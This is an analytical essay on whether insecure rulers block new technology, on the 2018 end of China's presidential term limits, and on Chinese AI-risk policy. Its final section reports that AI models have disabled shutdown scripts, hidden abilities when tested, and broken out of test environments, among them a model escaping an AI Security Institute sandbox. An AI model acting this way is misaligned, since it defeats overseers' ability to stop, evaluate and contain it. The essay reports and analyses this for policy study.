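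Acemoglu and Robinson also write that the Habsburg emperors made no attempt to develop an effective educational system. But Vienna and Prague had technical universities by 1815, according to *On the Industrial History of Austria* by ERIH, a network of industrial heritage sites. Coal mining and textiles grew in Moravia and heavy industry in Bohemia. The same history gives some support to the emperor's fears, because industry there strengthened Czech national feeling and sharpened conflicts within the empire.

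Later Habsburg governments tried to make railways safe for the monarchy instead of forbidding them. *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, an article on the empire's railways, reports that Vienna's East Station had to be built low so that the guns of the nearby Arsenal would have a clear line of fire into the city centre in an uprising.

### Russia under Nicholas I

Nicholas I became tsar in 1825, during an attempted revolt by army officers known as the Decembrists, and reigned until 1855. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway during his reign because the state feared that factories would gather revolutionary workers in cities and that trains would let them travel. They say the policy changed after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, when Alexander II built railways, freed the serfs and reformed the courts.

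But Nicholas had at least three railways built. RailStaff's *History of Russian Railways* (2015) describes a 23-kilometre line from St Petersburg that opened in 1837 and carried 726,000 passengers in its first year. A line from Warsaw to the Austrian frontier followed in 1848, and the 644-kilometre line from St Petersburg to Moscow opened in 1851.

Russian historians also disagree about who opposed railways. In *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, Kolpakov (2021) argues that Tsar Nicholas I pushed them through against his ministers, who objected mainly to the cost and doubted the benefits. In January 1835 the engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner proposed a network linking St Petersburg, Moscow and Kazan. He wanted a twenty-year monopoly on building railways in Russia, free state land and permanent ownership of the lines. The transport chief, Karl Toll, told Nicholas that Russia's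 waterways and climate made railways inadvisable.

The finance minister, Egor Kankrin, doubted that trains would carry goods cheaply enough to make a profit. He also feared that they would use up forests for fuel and cause unrest among peasants who earned money by carting. Russia had borrowed heavily abroad for a war with Turkey in 1828 and after the Polish uprising of 1831. Those debts could have led the government to refuse to pay for an unproven technology even if it did not fear revolution.

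Nicholas was more favourable. In a June 1835 note quoted in Levin's *The First Main Line in Russia* (2021), the tsar wrote that he was convinced of the usefulness of railways "as before", but doubted that Gerstner could raise the money. He approved only the short line from St Petersburg. In 1842 he ordered the Moscow line at public expense, although all the ministers opposed it, and put his son, the future Alexander II, in charge of the committee overseeing it. Kolpakov reports that the line had cost more than 64.6 million roubles by the time it opened in 1851.

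Some officials did have political worries. In a draft of their paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) quote Kankrin's complaint that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel" and fed "the restless spirit of our age". *The “Ruler Legend”* (Haywood, 1978) notes that the interior minister, Lev Perovsky, wanted the Moscow line to pass through Novgorod, partly because the city would be a good headquarters for the police watching the passengers. By then Tsar Nicholas had already approved the railway, and he chose the direct route anyway.

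Kolpakov relies heavily on histories published by the tsarist transport ministry, whose writers had reason to flatter an emperor, and Levin's article marks the Moscow line's 170th anniversary. Even so, the decision of 1842 is hard to reconcile with the claim that Nicholas blocked railways to protect his throne. Russia still built slowly, and at the end of his reign it had 980 versts of track (about 1,050 kilometres), or roughly 1.5% of the world's total. Lack of money and sceptical ministers may explain much of that. The evidence on railways does not settle whether Nicholas held back factories, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue with support from several historians.

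Nicholas also had a political reason to want some railways, since trains that might help rebels travel could also help the army reach them first. He approved the Warsaw line for military purposes, and its first use was to carry troops to crush an uprising in Hungary. Moving a military unit between St Petersburg and Moscow took over four weeks by road but 48 to 62 hours by train, according to Haywood.

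### Britain, Germany and Japan

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Britain tolerated industry because its landowners were secure. The House of Lords protected their interests until the early twentieth century, and Parliament extended the vote gradually, in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Many landowners also had money in trade. In 1846 they accepted the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. Industrialisation went ahead even though it reduced the value of land.

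The landowners did eventually lose power. The 2002 draft argues that they didn't block industry in anticipation because gradual concessions kept them in control for a long time. A short time horizon could also have kept them from blocking it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a landowner gives a loss of power fifty years away only about 8% of the weight of an immediate one, so he has little reason to fight a technology that threatens his grandchildren's position.

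In Prussia, the landed nobles known as Junkers at first opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. The government distrusted railways and was mainly interested in industries with military uses. Policy softened in the 1850s, when the old elite allied with parts of the middle class against peasants and workers. The German Empire's constitution later gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough in practice to block laws its conservative elite disliked. From the 1870s, tariffs protected the Junkers' grain.

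Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as a case of rulers secure enough to let industry grow. But much of that security came after industrialisation had begun, from a bargain between the Junkers and the new industrialists. They acknowledge that their model treats a ruler's security as given and doesn't explain how elites form such coalitions.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed in the emperor's name, banned almost all overseas trade. Britain's victory over China in 1842 and the arrival of American warships in Tokyo Bay in 1853 persuaded Japan's leaders that staying weak was more dangerous than changing. The shogunate fell in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government took power from the regional lords and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state. It also copied the Prussian constitution, with an upper house mainly for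 the elite. Japan fits the prediction about foreign threats well, although the shoguns who began to modernise did not keep power.

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2002 draft uses the United States as its example of a country with strong political competition. About 56% of adult white men voted in the 1828 presidential election. Federal and state governments both subsidised railways, and no landed aristocracy was in a position to stop them.

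### How much blocking explains

Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce estimates of industrial output per head by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which allow a rough check. The estimates are on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |
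| Spain | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Italy | 8 | 10 | 26 |

In 1860 Austria-Hungary's output per head was level with Spain's and slightly above Italy's, and Acemoglu and Robinson do not examine Spain or Italy as a case of blocking. Most of Germany's lead over Austria-Hungary appeared after 1860, when both governments were promoting industry. Output per head then almost tripled in Austria-Hungary and Japan, and rose more than fivefold in Germany. Hostile rulers may have delayed industry, but coal, capital, skills and markets must explain much of the difference.

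The model is also easy to fit to almost any case, because nobody measured how secure these rulers were. The rulers of imperial China and the Ottoman Empire look deeply entrenched, so under the model they should have welcomed new technology. The 2002 draft suggests that they were secure only while nothing changed, or were less secure than they seemed. Some Ottoman evidence supports this. Sultan Selim III began reforming the army and taxation in 1792, and a coalition of soldiers, judges and landholders deposed him in 1807. But researchers who infer a ruler's insecurity from his resistance to change cannot then use that insecurity to explain the resistance.

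Acemoglu and Robinson describe their readings of the cases as "necessarily speculative" and call for proper statistical tests. Arslanov (2016) argues that, in their wider theory of why some countries grow rich, they interpret historical cases with a systematic bias and understate other causes of growth. The political replacement effect is therefore better supported as an explanation of particular decisions, such as Francis's refusal, than of why whole countries fell behind.

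### Restraint that has little to do with safety

In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) compares the spread of AI to that of industry in the nineteenth century. He says that countries can respond very differently to such disruptions even when their institutions differ only slightly. If rulers respond to AI as Francis did to railways, they may restrain it without caring whether it is safe for the public.

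The earlier table shows that this kind of restraint is only weakly linked to danger. The ruler with a 60-point advantage blocks the technology even if it is perfectly safe, because he might lose his throne by allowing it. The ruler with a 100-point advantage allows it even if it carries some one-off risk of a catastrophe that would kill him and everyone else. If he values only the rewards of office, he will accept a risk of up to about 9%, since a 91% chance of 110 is worth about as much to him as a certain 100. A ruler who also values his own life, or anyone else's, would accept less.

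A ruler who fears revolt has reason to restrict AI that helps people organise or publish criticism, and this fear may have motivated some Chinese AI controls. He has much less reason to restrict a system that writes software or designs weapons for his own army, yet human operators could lose control of such a system even if it produced nothing political. The Prussian government made a similar distinction when it favoured industries with military uses and distrusted the rest.

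Controls imposed for political reasons may still reduce other dangers. Francis's ban on steam railways also prevented railway accidents. If a government requires its approval for every AI model before release because it fears criticism, it delays dangerous models along with harmless ones, and its inspectors may notice problems they were not looking for. But a developer could satisfy such a government by making a model politically obedient without making it easier to control.

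An AI takeover would also remove the ruler, so a ruler who believed it was likely would have a selfish reason to prevent it. The political replacement effect would then favour safety. However, no ruler has yet lost power to an AI, so rulers today have no warning comparable to what Francis saw happen to the king of France.

Fear of a foreign rival could also end restraint quickly, as it did in Japan after 1853. A ruler who had held AI back to avoid unrest might decide that falling behind was a greater threat to his position, even if AI had become no safer.

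Being more secure in office lengthens a ruler's time horizon, but it also removes a political reason to hold a technology back, especially if AI itself helps him stay in power.

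## China's removal of the presidential term limit in 2018

China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress, the country's parliament, removed that limit by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. Xi Jinping, then finishing his first term, would otherwise have had to give up the presidency in 2023.

The amendment removed the limit on Xi's presidency on a known day, so it seems to offer a cleaner test of the effects of a long time horizon than studies of long-serving autocrats do. But the presidency was never the main source of Xi's power, and observers disagree about how much the amendment changed his prospects of staying in power.

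### A limit on the weakest of three posts

China's top leader normally holds three posts at once. As general secretary he runs the Communist Party, as chairman of the Central Military Commission he commands the armed forces, and as president he is head of state. The party and military posts had no formal term limit.

Miller, in *Only Socialism Can Save China; Only Xi Jinping Can Save Socialism*, argues that the change mattered less than most people assumed. The president signs laws but can't veto them, and can proclaim martial law only after parliament has declared it. The amendment kept the two-term limits on the premier and the chairman of parliament, and added one for the head of the anti-corruption commission it created. The party's propaganda department, writing under a pseudonym in *People's Daily*, denied that the change meant life tenure.

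Miller also thinks the party elite gave Xi extra authority in 2012 because policy had stalled under his predecessor, Hu Jintao. If so, the elite may have let Xi stay on to finish carrying out the stalled policies, and his tenure would depend on how well he did this.

NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) also notes that the more powerful post of general secretary had no term limit but, unlike Miller, concludes that this made removing the limit on the presidency significant. Afterwards, no written rule set a date for the top leader to leave any of his three posts.

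Unwritten rules may have mattered more than the formal limit. According to Brookings' *7 things you need to know about lifting term limits*, published shortly before the vote, Deng Xiaoping introduced the limits in the 1980s to prevent another dictatorship like Mao Zedong's. By custom, party leaders also did not begin a new term after age 68, and a presumptive successor emerged several years in advance. Power had changed hands without visible turmoil since 1989. If Xi stayed on, other ambitious politicians would learn that they could ignore these customs too, and later successions might turn into open fights. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) likewise reported the vote as the end of collective leadership and orderly succession.

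Events since then partly support both arguments. Xi began a third term as general secretary in 2022, aged 69, so the custom on age did not hold for him. But the old constitution would not have prevented that third term, because it limited only the presidency. The clearest early sign that he would stay was probably the party congress of October 2017, which, as Miller notes, named nobody to train as his successor.

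### The succession as of late 2026

The party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on party discipline at its latest full session, held from 26 to 29 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The communiqué credits the party with two ways to escape the rise and fall of earlier regimes: public oversight of government and the party's own "self-reform". It does not mention Deng's remedy of making leaders step down on a schedule.

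The next party congress, due in October 2027, will choose the top leadership. Damien Ma writes in Carnegie Endowment's *The Spring and Autumn of Chinese Politics* (2026) that Xi clearly intends to serve a fourth term as general secretary, which would last until 2032. Pak (2026) reports in *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* that this is commonly expected. Willy Lam, a veteran China watcher at the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, expects Xi to keep all three of his posts until late 2032, when Xi will be 79 (Central News Agency, *學者：中共五中全會為21大鋪路 習近平料連任3職未見接班人*, 2026). Other commentators had suggested that critics might force Xi to give up one of the posts.

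Xi has named no successor. The China scholar Xulio Ríos suggests watching Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has picked him, according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). Researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the same report, think naming an heir would give power to a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully predict or control, while waiting protects his authority for now but leaves nobody ready to take over. Olson expected absolute rulers to have this problem.

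Xi has removed many of the people around him. In November 2024 the defence ministry suspended Admiral Miao Hua, who oversaw political work in the armed forces. He was the second member of the Central Military Commission to fall since 2022, according to ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping’s Purges Have Escalated. Here’s Why They Are Unlikely to Stop* (2025). The 2025 plenum confirmed the expulsion of nine senior officials, including a vice-chairman of the commission, and the 2026 plenum confirmed 33 more. By then the commission had shrunk from seven men to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, a leading figure in the military's anti-corruption campaign.

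### What losing the end date did to Xi's horizon

Removing a term limit lets rulers stay longer, but it may also make each year in office more dangerous for them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) summarises research on why autocracies have term limits. A limit reassures ambitious politicians that the top job will fall vacant and that they can compete for it by rising through the regime. Without one, they may have to wait for the ruler to die, and some will prefer to plot a coup.

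The table uses illustrative numbers to compare how much weight three rulers give to a future loss that they would feel only while in office, ignoring ordinary impatience. The first must leave in five years and has a 2% chance of losing office in each year before then. The other two have no end date. One has the same 2% annual chance of losing office, and the other has an 8% chance because his rivals no longer wait for him to leave.

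| Years until the loss | Must leave after five years (2% hazard until then) | No end date, 2% hazard | No end date, 8% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% | 78% |
| 6 | 0% | 89% | 61% |
| 10 | 0% | 82% | 43% |
| 15 | 0% | 74% | 29% |

If the hazard rises, removing the term limit makes the ruler care more about harm after the fifth year and less about harm before it. He has more reason to prepare for a danger ten years away, but also more reason to devote this year's effort to protecting himself.

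The first column exaggerates the change for Xi, because he might have kept the party and military posts anyway. If he already had an even chance of staying in power past the fifth year, with an 8% hazard from then on, his weight on a loss ten years away would have been about 30%, and removing the limit would have raised it only to 43%. The more convincing Miller's argument is, the smaller the expected effect.

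Nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi's actual risk of losing office has risen or fallen since the amendment. He has held power for more than eight years since then, and his purges have removed generals who might have organised a coup. But Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Infobae, warn that Xi has also purged his own allies, and that replacing them will not restore the lost trust. Old age now limits his tenure more than any rule does, and his yearly risk of death rises as he gets older.

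A safe retirement has also become less certain. A president who retires on schedule, as his colleagues have, can expect to be left alone. In October 2026 the Chinese authorities were reportedly investigating Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing, eight years after he retired. Ma sees this as a sign that retired members of the elite are not safe. A ruler who allows such cases has less reason to trust his own successor to leave him alone, and so has a stronger motive to stay in office until he dies. This gives him a larger personal stake in who governs next, but no more reason to worry about floods or dangerous technology.

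### Officials who depend on one man

Xi can't carry out a long-term policy alone, so the time horizons of the officials below him also matter. The figures for purges and punishments give a rough idea of the risks these officials face.

| Group | What happened | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Party members (about 100 million) | Discipline bodies punished 680,000 people from January to September 2026 | about 1% |
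| Full members of the Central Committee | 35 came under investigation or lost their seats in parliament | about 5% |
| Military commission members other than Xi | 5 of 6 gone between 2022 and October 2026 | about 36% |

The second estimate assumes that these 35 people and the 162 full members who attended the plenum were roughly the whole committee, and that the 35 cases occurred over four years. The first estimate includes minor punishments after which people kept their jobs. Even so, the risk appears to rise steeply with rank. A commander with a 36% annual hazard gives a loss three years away a weight of about 26%, and a loss ten years away about 1%.

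Anti-corruption purges began well before 2018, so the amendment can't explain all of this danger. It did remove the prospect of a new leader on a known date. Officials who had fallen out of favour could once hope to recover under the next general secretary, and those in favour could prepare for the handover. Now an official's career may end because he loses Xi's trust or because Xi leaves power.

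Suppose an official has a 10% chance each year of losing his post for reasons unrelated to the leader. If the leader's departure would not affect him, he has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If he would also lose his post when the leader left, and the leader had a 5% chance of leaving each year, his chance would drop to 21%. Removing the term limit could therefore lengthen the leader's time horizon while shortening those of the thousands of officials who work for him.

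Brookings predicted in early 2018 that lower-ranking officials would wait for guidance and stop offering suggestions, and that displays of loyalty would replace frank debate inside the party. The Brookings podcast *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026) discusses purges on a scale unseen since Mao, which have frightened officials at every level. In a speech published in October 2026, Xi complained that officials ignore or misapply some directives, and that some profess loyalty while doing as they please. His complaints fit the prediction, but a party of 100 million people would be hard to control under any leader.

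Some dictators' advisers hid bad news from them, and warnings about slow or unlikely dangers may also never reach the ruler. An engineer who reports that a dam might fail in twenty years gains little if he is right, but may lose his job this year if the report embarrasses someone.

Brookings also predicted that older party leaders would cite Xi's example and refuse to retire, but this has not happened so far. Lam thinks the custom of retiring at 68 could still remove several of them in 2027, including the premier, Li Qiang, and Cai Qi, who runs the party's central office. If he is right, Xi will have an open-ended term while most of his senior colleagues leave on schedule, and few will be in office long enough to become his rivals.

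### Leaders elsewhere who tried to stay

Many other leaders have tried to outstay a term limit. Versteeg and colleagues examined what 234 incumbents in 106 countries did when their terms ran out after 2000. About a third tried to stay in power, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. Outside the strongest democracies, a leader who reached a limit therefore had perhaps a one-in-three chance of overstaying. A legal departure date is less binding than it looks, and a leader who may get round it has some reason to care about what happens after that date.

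None of the leaders simply ignored the constitution. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, as China did, and the others used less direct methods.

- **A new constitution.** Some leaders argued that a new constitution restarted the count of their terms. This worked every time.
- **The courts.** Some asked judges to interpret the limit away, which failed only once. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only one to halt an attempt to overstay.
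- **A loyal successor.** Some tried to rule through a replacement, as Vladimir Putin did through Dmitry Medvedev in Russia. This failed two-thirds of the time.
- **Delayed elections.** Some cited political instability as a reason to postpone the vote.

Attempts to amend constitutional term limits failed in 40% of cases, mostly because of widespread public resistance. In Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the parliament. Chinese citizens had no comparable way to resist. Hong Kong Free Press reported that censors rushed to suppress an unusual burst of online criticism before the vote.

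Versteeg and colleagues left Xi out of their data because his second term had not yet ended and he could still have stepped down on time. Their results help explain why he might have wanted to keep the presidency, even though the office is weak. Most leaders who tried to hand their post to an ally lost control of the ally or never got him into office. That risk would have been smaller for Xi because he would have kept command of the party and the army.

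In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a term limit that forces them out only temporarily, because they can hope to return. China's old rule was such a limit, banning only a third consecutive term, but Xi removed it anyway. One exception does not refute a claim about likelihood, and they were mainly concerned with presidents who face opposition parties.

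There is less evidence on how leaders govern after they evade a term limit, since Versteeg and colleagues studied only how leaders stay in office. The main fear they describe is that a president who stays for many terms will fill the courts and agencies with loyal appointees until the whole government works for him. Dixon and Landau add that a forced break gives other parties time to grow stronger, which makes serious damage to democracy less likely.

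Courts helped the incumbent to stay in 30% of the successful attempts, which gives some support to these fears. Investors have little reason to trust a court that has interpreted away a plain two-term limit with a property dispute against the president. This weakens the protection that Olson thought let people in democracies plan ahead. But a leader who evades a limit may, like some long-serving autocrats, have less reason to seize property as he becomes more secure. Most evasion attempts also happened in countries where democracy was already weak, so poor government after an attempt may have begun before it.

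### Why 2018 proves little on its own

Comparing the years before and after the amendment can't test Park's suggestion that Xi's longer stay may lower China's development, because China is one country and other things changed soon after the vote. The Brookings commentary on term limits noted that the Trump administration was already considering severe trade measures against China in early 2018. A trade war followed, and then the Covid-19 pandemic. These events could explain any change in China's growth, debt or safety rules after 2018.

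Even the starting date is uncertain. Miller reports that the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, set up a group on 29 September 2017, more than five months before the vote, to draft the constitutional changes. Xi may have expected to stay on since then, or since he took power in 2012. If he was already planning for a long reign in 2016, a comparison that uses 2018 as the starting date would find no effect even if his long horizon had shaped every major decision.

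Brookings thought the amendment reflected the leadership's deep concern about instability, including mounting debt and disappointing economic reforms. This creates a further problem, because the same concern could have led any leader to tighten control or plan further ahead, with or without a term limit.

The failed attempts to stay in office that Versteeg and colleagues recorded could support a better test. Leaders who tried to stay and failed were probably more like those who succeeded than either group was like leaders who left willingly. Researchers could compare how the countries of the first two groups invested in flood defences or disease surveillance over the next ten years. The comparison would be imperfect, because public protest caused most of the failures, and a public that can stop a president from overstaying may also be able to make the next one govern better.

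## China's long-range plans and its policy on AI risk

Most of China's long-range goals were set before 2018, when parliament removed the term limit on Xi's presidency. This counts against the popular explanation that China plans far ahead because its leaders are secure enough to think in decades. If that were the reason, Chinese plans should have reached further ahead after 2018 than under leaders who had to leave on schedule.

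### Goals that outlast every leader

China has used five-year plans since 1953, according to *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026). In 1987, under Deng Xiaoping, the Communist Party set a goal of reaching the level of a moderately developed country by the middle of the 21st century. Hu Jintao's government published a science and technology plan in 2006 that ran to 2020, although Hu could not stay president beyond 2013. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the national AI plan in July 2017, eight months before China abolished presidential term limits. Its goals were for Chinese AI to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030.

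| Target year | Goal | Year leaders adopted it | Xi's age in the target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Lead the world in AI | 2017 | 77 |
| 2035 | "Basically" complete modernisation | 2017 | 82 |
| 2049 | Become a great modern country by the People's Republic's centenary | 1997, in an earlier form | 96 |
| 2060 | Reach carbon neutrality | 2020 | 107 |

Like Mexico's PRI, the Chinese Communist Party has had a longer time horizon than its leaders. The 2017 AI plan is weak evidence of this on its own, because Xi may already have expected to stay in office. Hu's plan is better evidence, because he left on schedule with more than seven years of the plan remaining.

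Xi can't expect to be in office in 2049 or 2060. He may care about the goals set for those years for the party's sake or for his reputation, but he gives up little by announcing them. Nearer targets are better evidence of what he is willing to sacrifice.

### From a goal to a target

The planning commission began preliminary work on the 2026–2030 plan in December 2023, according to Wikiwand's article *Fifteenth five-year plan*. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee considered a set of recommendations, which Xi presented himself (Xi 2025, *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*). The government drafted an outline based on them, and parliament approved it on 12 March 2026 (Xinhua, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*). Ministries, provinces and cities write their own plans to match.

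The outline, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has 20 headline indicators. Twelve are "anticipatory", meaning the government hopes to reach them mainly through markets and incentives. The other eight are binding and cover years of schooling, carbon intensity, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The central government divides binding targets among ministries and provinces and considers them when it evaluates officials.

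Some binding targets require little change. Average fine-particle pollution in cities has to fall only from 28 micrograms per cubic metre to below 27. Carbon emissions per unit of GDP have to fall by 17% over five years, but total emissions could still rise if the economy grew by more than about 3.8% a year. Stricter targets can backfire. In 2010, as the deadline for an energy-saving target approached, some local governments shut factories and cut off electricity to homes.

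The outline of China's five-year plan aims to lay the foundation for doubling GDP per head between 2020 and 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7% a year. None of its 20 indicators measures AI safety. The closest indicators cover the digital economy's core industries, which should grow from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5%, and research spending, which should rise by more than 7% a year and so be at least 40% higher after five years. Both targets are classed as "anticipatory", which means they are not binding.

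### Officials who move before the plan ends

Local party secretaries and mayors carry out most of a plan. Their nominal term is five years, the same length as the plan, but Eaton and Kostka, drawing on fieldwork from 2010 to 2012, found that local leaders changed office every three to four years (*Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?*, 2014). The party moves them partly so that they carry out central orders instead of building local loyalties. Eaton and Kostka concluded that officials with so little time tend to choose quick, low-quality ways of meeting environmental goals.

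An official who arrives at the start of a plan and leaves after three and a half years will be gone before the final results come in. Unlike a governor in her last term, he usually still wants promotion, so he has a strong reason to produce results his superiors will notice before he moves.

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Incentives and Outcomes*, found that city leaders were more likely to win promotion when their cities spent more on transport, while spending on the environment brought no such advantage. A mayor therefore had more to gain from building a road than a sewage plant, whichever the city needed more. This doesn't prove that the money was wasted, since some of the roads were surely useful.

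In *Pollution for Promotion*, Jia studied provincial governors who gained a political connection when a former colleague joined the party's highest committee. Pollution in their provinces then rose. Jia argues that good growth figures help a governor more when he has a patron, so he pushes harder for growth and accepts dirtier industry. These governors didn't have less time in office than before, so a short horizon alone can't explain the rise, and what their superiors rewarded also mattered.

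The central government has since given environmental targets more weight, which may have weakened these effects. AI safety has no comparable target. A mayor can cite a data centre he attracted at his next evaluation, but he would have no result to cite if he asked a local developer to delay a dangerous model.

### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese officials have written about extreme AI risks in increasing detail. The main documents come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee wrote that it could not rule out that future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself,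 become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

The 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said this referred to threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about both loss of control and the misuse of open models.

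TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals with behaviour that researchers have already observed. Some models that were told to shut down disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others hid their abilities when they detected they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. The committee also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that humans may be unable to foresee and control its speed and direction.

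The framework makes innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the "starting point and end point", so officials can emphasise either. It calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks but does not propose a level of capability at which developers must stop.

TC260's list of risks also includes other countries' export controls on chips and software. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who promises AI *anquan* may therefore be thinking of a runaway model, a data leak, a shortage of chips or a threat to the party.

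In July 2025 China's main AI conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It contained detailed safety proposals, but it remained unclear how anyone would implement them, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China. A year later Xi told the same conference that AI should "always remain under human control".

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it was unlikely in the near term. A patient planner would also consider how much damage it could do. Suppose a data leak is almost certain to cost $1 billion this year, while loss of control has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing $10 trillion in ten years. At a discount rate of about 5% a year, loss of control has an expected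 cost of about $6 billion today, but a ranking by near-term likelihood would still put the leak first.

### Which rules are binding

The framework is not mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. The table compares it with the other main measures.

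| Measure | Date | Relevance to extreme risks | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on online content and labels for AI-generated media | Various | Little | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | Covers self-replication, power-seeking and self-improvement | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | General safety proposals | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Mentions AI safety in general terms | Yes, but the AI clause adds no new duties |
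| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Ask developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Guidance, not a law |
| Rules on AI companions | In force July 2026 | Little | Yes |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers the Cybersecurity Law's AI clause, and its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the companion rules. The May guidelines come closest to a rule against loss of control. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official said China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, so this division may change.

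For now, China's binding AI rules mostly protect the party, consumers and children. Lee writes that Chinese developers worry less about reaching some future level of capability than about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which could end their business. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

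These priorities fit the political replacement effect, as did Francis I's refusal of a railway. Content filters won't stop an agent from disabling its own shutdown script, but the regulator that enforces content rules also supervises TC260 and already requires security assessments. It could add tests for loss of control without a new agency, though its inspectors would have to know how to run them.

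Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Chinese bodies with authority over AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models, and describes a similar problem in the United States. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a safety benchmark Chinese authorities began building in July 2026 was meant to address more ordinary problems, such as data leaks and false answers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that another state-backed benchmark has expanded to cover frontier risks.

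### Research, money and company promises

Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to Concordia AI figures in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Twenty of the 28 main research groups are at universities. Two months of data can't establish a steady trend, and paper counts are a poor measure of funding.

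There seems to be no published total for state spending on AI safety, so nobody can compare it directly with spending on AI. EconoTimes quotes the essayist Nick Corvino as saying that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". His remark is weak evidence about total funding, because most safety work takes place inside universities and state-backed laboratories.

The government has been much more specific about adoption. Its "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Lee notes that local officials have their own reasons to build computing centres and demonstrate adoption.

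Chinese companies have made safety promises that the state doesn't enforce. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers from several countries agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their commitments, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published both a risk framework and test results.

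These efforts have not kept Chinese models contained. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have escaped similar controls.

### A state that can wait, or one that wants to lead

China's leaders may be patient enough to wait for dangerous AI to become safer. They have revised the framework every year, treating loss of control more seriously each time. Xi has repeatedly called for human control, and after he visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced regular talks on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers who believe this have less reason to wait, however patient they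 are.

On the other reading, China's long-range aim is to lead in AI, and patience means investing steadily until it does. China states that aim openly in its 2017 plan, and in its 2026–2030 outline it seeks a "leading or co-leading position" in more fields of technology. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Lee also finds little sign in published military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

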